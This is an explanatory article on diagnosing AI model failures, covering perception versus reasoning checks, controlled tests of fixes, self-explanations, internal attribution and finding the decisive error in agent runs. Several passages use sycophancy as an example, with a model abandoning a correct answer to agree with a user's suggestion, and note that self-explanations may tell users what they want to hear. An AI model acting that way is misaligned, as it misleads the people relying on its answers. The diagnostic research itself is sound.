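One answer can contain several errors. A model may miscount the disks in a picture and then make an illegal move. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test built on interactive picture puzzles, assigns each failure to the earliest error without which the model would most likely have succeeded. A researcher who relabelled all 380 failures by hand agreed with the automatic labels 90.3% of the time.

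It makes sense to check perception first, because a misreading affects every later step. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models verified descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed before. They still failed the rest despite having correct descriptions, which points to errors in reasoning. The study did not include the leading closed models.

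Replacing a picture with text to check for a perception error can mislead, because some models handle text less well than pictures. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested how models learn a visual concept from a few examples. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 0.530 with the pictures but 0.460 with a correct list of their features. A tester who saw that drop might wrongly rule out a perception error.

The same study therefore also made the opposite change, passing each model's own reading of the pictures to a program that reasons perfectly, and compared the gain with that from supplying correct features. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.849 with correct features and 0.793 with perfect reasoning, so misreading was at least as much of a problem for it as reasoning. For the Qwen3-VL models, reasoning was the larger problem, and a better reading of the pictures would have left most of their difficulty in place.

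## Checking a diagnosis by what the fix does

Once the earlier checks have suggested a cause, the developer can test it by trying a fix. The developer should be able to predict from the diagnosis which fix will help, which will not, and on which questions.

Suppose a model names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate after a user suggests him, and the developer suspects sycophancy. If that diagnosis is right, removing the user's suggestion should correct the answer. If the model still says "Murakami", the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. The same change should not help with questions that the model gets wrong when nobody has suggested an answer.

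A fix that works is weak evidence of the cause, because the same fix may work for several causes. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because its tokens hide them or because it loses count. Spelling the word out helps with both problems, whereas counting words in a list tests only the counting.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Some wrong answers become right when the model tries again. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 536 web tasks that teams of software agents had failed. Rerunning a task from the start, up to three times and with no hint, repaired 37 of the failures. Asking the team to reflect on its failed answer before trying again repaired only 23. A developer who had tried only reflection would probably have credited reflection with all 23 repairs.

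A task that succeeded once can also fail by chance when it is rerun. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, 39 failed at least once.

Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the fault is gone. In one task, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but it could not extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun, it still lacked the records but gave the correct answer, 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns.

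A tester needs to rerun the unchanged question as many times as the repaired one. If the fix adds text to the prompt, the tester also needs a control prompt with the same length and format but without the content that is supposed to help.

In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), putting French–English vocabulary before English test questions seemed to improve a small French model's scores by 5 to 9 percentage points on three tests. But the prompts with and without the vocabulary also used different answer templates. With the same template, the vocabulary added 2.33 points and unrelated text added 2.60, so the remaining gain did not come from the translations.

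Telling a model about its earlier errors may not help it fix them. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small programming models four tries at each of 40 hard cases. The models passed the visible tests in 10 cases when given information about their earlier errors, and in 12 when given a placebo that kept the format but removed the useful content. The sample is too small to show that the placebo works as well as the error information, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. But the results give no evidence that the error information helped.

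Controls can also confirm that content matters. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) tested a language model on identifying the values expressed in political texts. The model scored slightly but consistently higher with passages retrieved for each sentence than with random passages from the same collection, which hardly helped.

### New questions and new errors

A developer who tries many fixes on the same failures will find one that looks good by luck. Suppose each of 50 failures has a 10% chance of coming out right on any rerun. A useless prompt will then appear to fix five on average, but the best of ten useless ones will typically appear to fix about eight. The developer should choose a fix on one set of failures and measure it on a held-out set. The held-out set should include related tasks, since training a model to count one letter made it worse at giving a word's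 length.

Testing a fix must also include questions that the model already answers correctly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compared ways of repairing language models' formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. When a language model diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke 11.8% of the correct descriptions, compared with 1.3% for a method with rule-based diagnosis. The repairs based on the language model's diagnosis also did more harm than good overall. On the planning problems, they fixed 159 descriptions and broke 254.

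Replacing the model carries the same risk. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) describes a question about a teacher who gives five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly counted 33 classes. The newer Qwen3 read the question as one class per weekday and counted 13.

A complete test of a fix looks like this:

1. Label each failure with its suspected cause, and write down how many failures of each kind the fix should correct.
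2. Divide the failures at random into two sets. Use one to choose and adjust the fix.
3. On the other set, run the unchanged question, the control prompt and the fix, several times each.
4. Run all three on a sample of questions that the model had answered correctly.
5. Compare the results with the predictions, separately for each suspected cause.

### A batch of 200 failures

An invented example shows why the last step matters. A model fails 200 questions, and the developer connects it to a search tool. Suppose retrieval corrects 60% of the errors that come from missing facts, 30% of the recall failures and none of the others. The table shows what happens with two different mixtures of causes:

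| Cause | Batch A | Corrected | Batch B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading fault | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Missing fact | 40 | 24 | 120 | 72 |
| Recall failure | 90 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Reasoning slip | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 51 | 200 | 75 |

The tool corrects 25.5% of batch A and 37.5% of batch B, although its success rate on each kind of error is the same in both. A developer who saw only the totals might think the search had improved between the two tests.

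The total also says little about the cause. In batch A, 27 of the 51 corrected answers were recall failures, so most of the tool's successes were on facts that the model already had. Bayes' rule gives the general relation. For a factual error that the fix has corrected,

odds of missing fact to recall failure = odds before the fix × (success rate on missing facts / success rate on recall failures)

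In batch A, the fix's success raises the odds that the fact was missing from 40/90, or 0.44, to 0.89, so the chance rises from 31% to only 47%. In batch B, the same success would mean a 96% chance that the fact was missing.

A fix helps tell two causes apart if it works much more often on one than on the other. Suppose rewording corrects half of the recall failures but only 5% of the errors caused by missing facts, through lucky guesses. In batch A, it would correct 45 recall failures and 2 errors caused by missing facts, so an error that rewording corrects has a 96% chance of being a recall failure.

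The mixture of failures also determines which fix is best. If switching on thinking corrects 60% of the recall failures and nothing else, it corrects 54 errors in batch A, slightly more than retrieval does. In batch B it corrects only 6, while retrieval corrects 75. A company that copies the best fix from another company's test may therefore choose badly, even if the test was sound.

A developer who had labelled all 130 factual errors in batch A as missing facts would have expected 78 corrections but seen only 51. That shortfall is a reason to doubt the labels. It could also mean that the search is poor, so the developer should check whether the model gets the uncorrected questions right when they are reworded.

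A fix can also cause new errors, which reduce its net gain. Suppose the 200 failures came from a test of 1,000 questions, and adding retrieval makes the model get 4% of the other 800 wrong. Those 32 new errors cut the gain in batch A from 51 to 19. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that retrieval caused losses of this kind.

Measuring a fix's success rate for each cause requires enough cases of each. With only 40 cases of missing facts, a measured success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

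### When one answer has two causes

The table puts every failure in one row, but a wrong answer can have two causes. Suppose the model doesn't know who won the 2023 prize, and it also gives way to users. The developer can remove the user's opinion, supply a passage with the answer, or do both:

| | No passage | Passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests Murakami | Murakami | Murakami |
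| No suggestion | Annie Ernaux | Jon Fosse |

When a model both lacks a fact and defers to the user's opinion, neither supplying the fact nor removing the opinion will correct its answer alone. A developer who tried these changes one at a time would reject both diagnoses, although both were right. If 10 of the 30 sycophantic failures in batch A also involve a missing fact, removing the user's opinion can correct at most 20 of the 30, barring a lucky guess.

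The opposite can also happen, where either change alone is enough. The model might hold the fact weakly, so that it names Fosse either when the user makes no suggestion or when it sees the passage. It is then not useful to ask which of the two was the real cause. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same in agents, where several different changes could each repair one failed run. Failures of both kinds should have their own row in the table, or the developer will credit whichever fix they tried first.

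### Asking the model why it was wrong

Asking the model why it failed is the quickest way to get a diagnosis, and it will usually give one, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt the explanation. A model has no access to the process that produced its answer, it may say what the user seems to want to hear, and being asked to explain an answer may change that answer. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that models with similar accuracy can explain their decisions quite differently.

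A model's reports about its own state, such as "I was uncertain", are poor evidence of that state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) changed how a situation was described while keeping the model's actual state the same, and the model's reports changed with the description.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed an author's age and then explained their mistakes. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, and the paper found it was also the most biased. The paper concludes that such explanations are plausible text, not reports of the model's actual reasoning. But a model that relies on stereotypes may be right when it attributes its mistakes to them, so the result is better evidence that naming a fault doesn't prevent it.

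Other studies found useful information in models' explanations of their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict how another model would answer. Reading that model's explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a change to the input that would change their answer. The changes that larger models named worked much more often.

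These findings are compatible, because an explanation can help with prediction on average and still be wrong about a particular error. A developer can ask the model what change to the question would have led to a different answer, then make that change in a new chat. If the answer stays the same, the explanation has failed the test.

### Tracing a wrong word back through the model

Internal attribution tries to find the cause in the model's calculations. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied it to 926 failures of small open models on four ordinary benchmarks. For each failure, the procedure was as follows:

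1. Find the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong.
2. Find another token that leads the model to a correct answer when put in its place.
3. Subtract the second token's score, or logit, from the first token's. Keep the case only if the difference is above 1, which means that the model found the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.
4. Trace this difference back through the layers and divide it among the tokens in the text so far. A positive share favoured the wrong token, and a negative share favoured the right one.

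In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The trace showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the model less likely to write one, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly had.

The method's main limit is that it doesn't apply to most failures, because many have no single wrong token, or no replacement that lets the model recover. Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair for only about a fifth of all failures, with a range of 17% to 41% across benchmarks. Within that fifth, the shares of the input tokens revealed a pattern in most failures on the instruction-following, tool-use and programming tests. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even after a trace through the layers.

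Tan and colleagues also hid the tokens with the largest shares. On average, hiding about two was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token. That supports the traces, although deleting a word can change an answer for other reasons. Even if a trace shows the model underweighting an instruction, we can't tell from it whether a clearer prompt, more training or a larger model would fix the problem.

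### Information that a model holds but may not use

Linear probes can't show whether the model uses the information they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that an accurate probe may have picked up the format of a task instead of what the researchers wanted to measure.

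*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. Changing the activations for the same parts in the middle layers did affect the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. A developer who used probe accuracy to find the cause in these models would have chosen activations that did not affect the answer.

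An intervention can confirm where an error arises without offering a way to correct it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies calculations in which a model's only mistake is one wrong plus or minus sign. For example, Qwen 2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 on one problem because of a single minus sign. In five open models, the preference for the wrong sign mostly arose in the last quarter of the layers.

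The researchers used 1,000 cases to find a direction in the activations that represents the sign, then tested it on 2,253 new cases. They had settled most of their predictions beforehand, and 23 of 29 were correct. In one type of problem, subtracting the direction from Llama 3.3-70B's activations changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs to plus, while random directions had no such effect.

The same change left all 72 correct plus signs intact but made correct minus signs wrong, because it pushes the model towards plus whatever the right answer is. This shows that the direction affects the sign, but the change is not a usable repair. In Phi-4, the sign arose just as late, but the change corrected almost nothing because about 15 layers contributed to the decision.

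### The decisive error in an agent's run

Diagnosis is harder when an agent takes dozens of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that runs often exceed 40 steps and that an early mistake may become visible only at the end. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed.

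In one example, an agent has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. It retrieves a table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so the answer given at step 19 is five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16. Because the table was correct, a better search tool would not have helped.

The definition depends on what would happen if someone corrected the step, but most diagnoses come from reading the log. Even people find it hard to diagnose a failure this way. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 human diagnoses from Who&When, a standard collection of failed runs, and considered 14 of them uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts with different mistakes, and in others two agents both contributed to the failure.

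The tool DoVer tests a diagnosis by restoring the run up to the suspected step, changing the plan or instruction there, and letting the agents continue. It does this three times. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) explains that the agents have to continue because editing a finished log can't show whether they would have recovered from a fault or passed it on.

On three sets of web and general tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 diagnoses:

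| Result | Meaning | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three runs succeed | 49 |
| Partly validated | The agents carry out the change and get further, but most runs fail | 16 |
| Refuted | The agents carry out the change but get hardly any further | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Everything else, often because the agents did not carry out the change | 123 |

One refuted diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had opened it. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, and this failed because the agent had no tool for it, not because the diagnosis was wrong. After the researchers added one and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

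The label "validated" is a little generous, because it doesn't require an unchanged replay to fail. Luan and colleagues' experiment has a better control, a change at a random step, which repaired 3.7% of the runs. A change at a step where a program had detected symptoms of failure repaired 20.2%. The symptoms were clearly useful, but they determined both where to intervene and what to say, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

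### How well programs diagnose agents

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, present a tool called AgentScope that reads logs without replaying them. It turns the log into a graph of linked steps, checks the graph separately for ten types of failure, and then picks the one that best explains the outcome. They tested it on 303 runs into which they had inserted a failure, so that they knew the right diagnosis:

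| Method | Names the type of failure | Finds the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole log | 18–21% | 2–4% |
| AgentScope | 42–46% | 28–31% |

This is a large improvement, but the tool still misses the type in more than half of the runs. The test also favours it somewhat, because the inserted failures came from the same ten types AgentScope checks for, and a diagnosis counted as right if any type it named was correct. On Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found the exact step about as often as the best simpler method.

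Finding the step where a run went wrong is easier than naming what went wrong there. On 300 runs from a newer collection, Deng and colleagues' tool found the exact step in 76% to 80% of cases but named the type of failure in only 34% to 41%, compared with 24% to 28% for the other methods they tested. Even a correct type may not determine the fix, because labels such as "stopped too early" describe what an agent did without explaining why it did it.

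Deng and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses were useful. They gave the diagnoses to a system that uses earlier runs to write advice for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method. Showing that the gain came from the diagnoses being correct would require comparing them with equally detailed but wrong ones.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail to name the faulty step in an agent's log because they can't recognise it. They trained probes on seven open models with up to seven billion parameters. On short logs, averaging nine steps, the probes found the faulty step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11% to 24%, so the models encode the faulty step better than they report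 it.

Part of this gap may come from the comparison. The probes were trained on logs with the faulty step marked, so they could have picked up the annotators' habits, while the prompted models had no such training. But Zheng and colleagues also found attention heads that tended to focus on the faulty step, and fed those heads' selection into the heads that produce the answer. This intervention, which they call grafting, raised accuracy on the short logs to between 22% and 38%, so the models could use at least some of the information.

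Leading models do better when simply asked. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short logs, more than any of the probes on small models. On logs averaging 29 steps, the best result was 39%, from Claude Opus 4.8. At that accuracy, a developer can use the model's answer to choose which step to change first, but still has to replay the run to check whether it was the right one.
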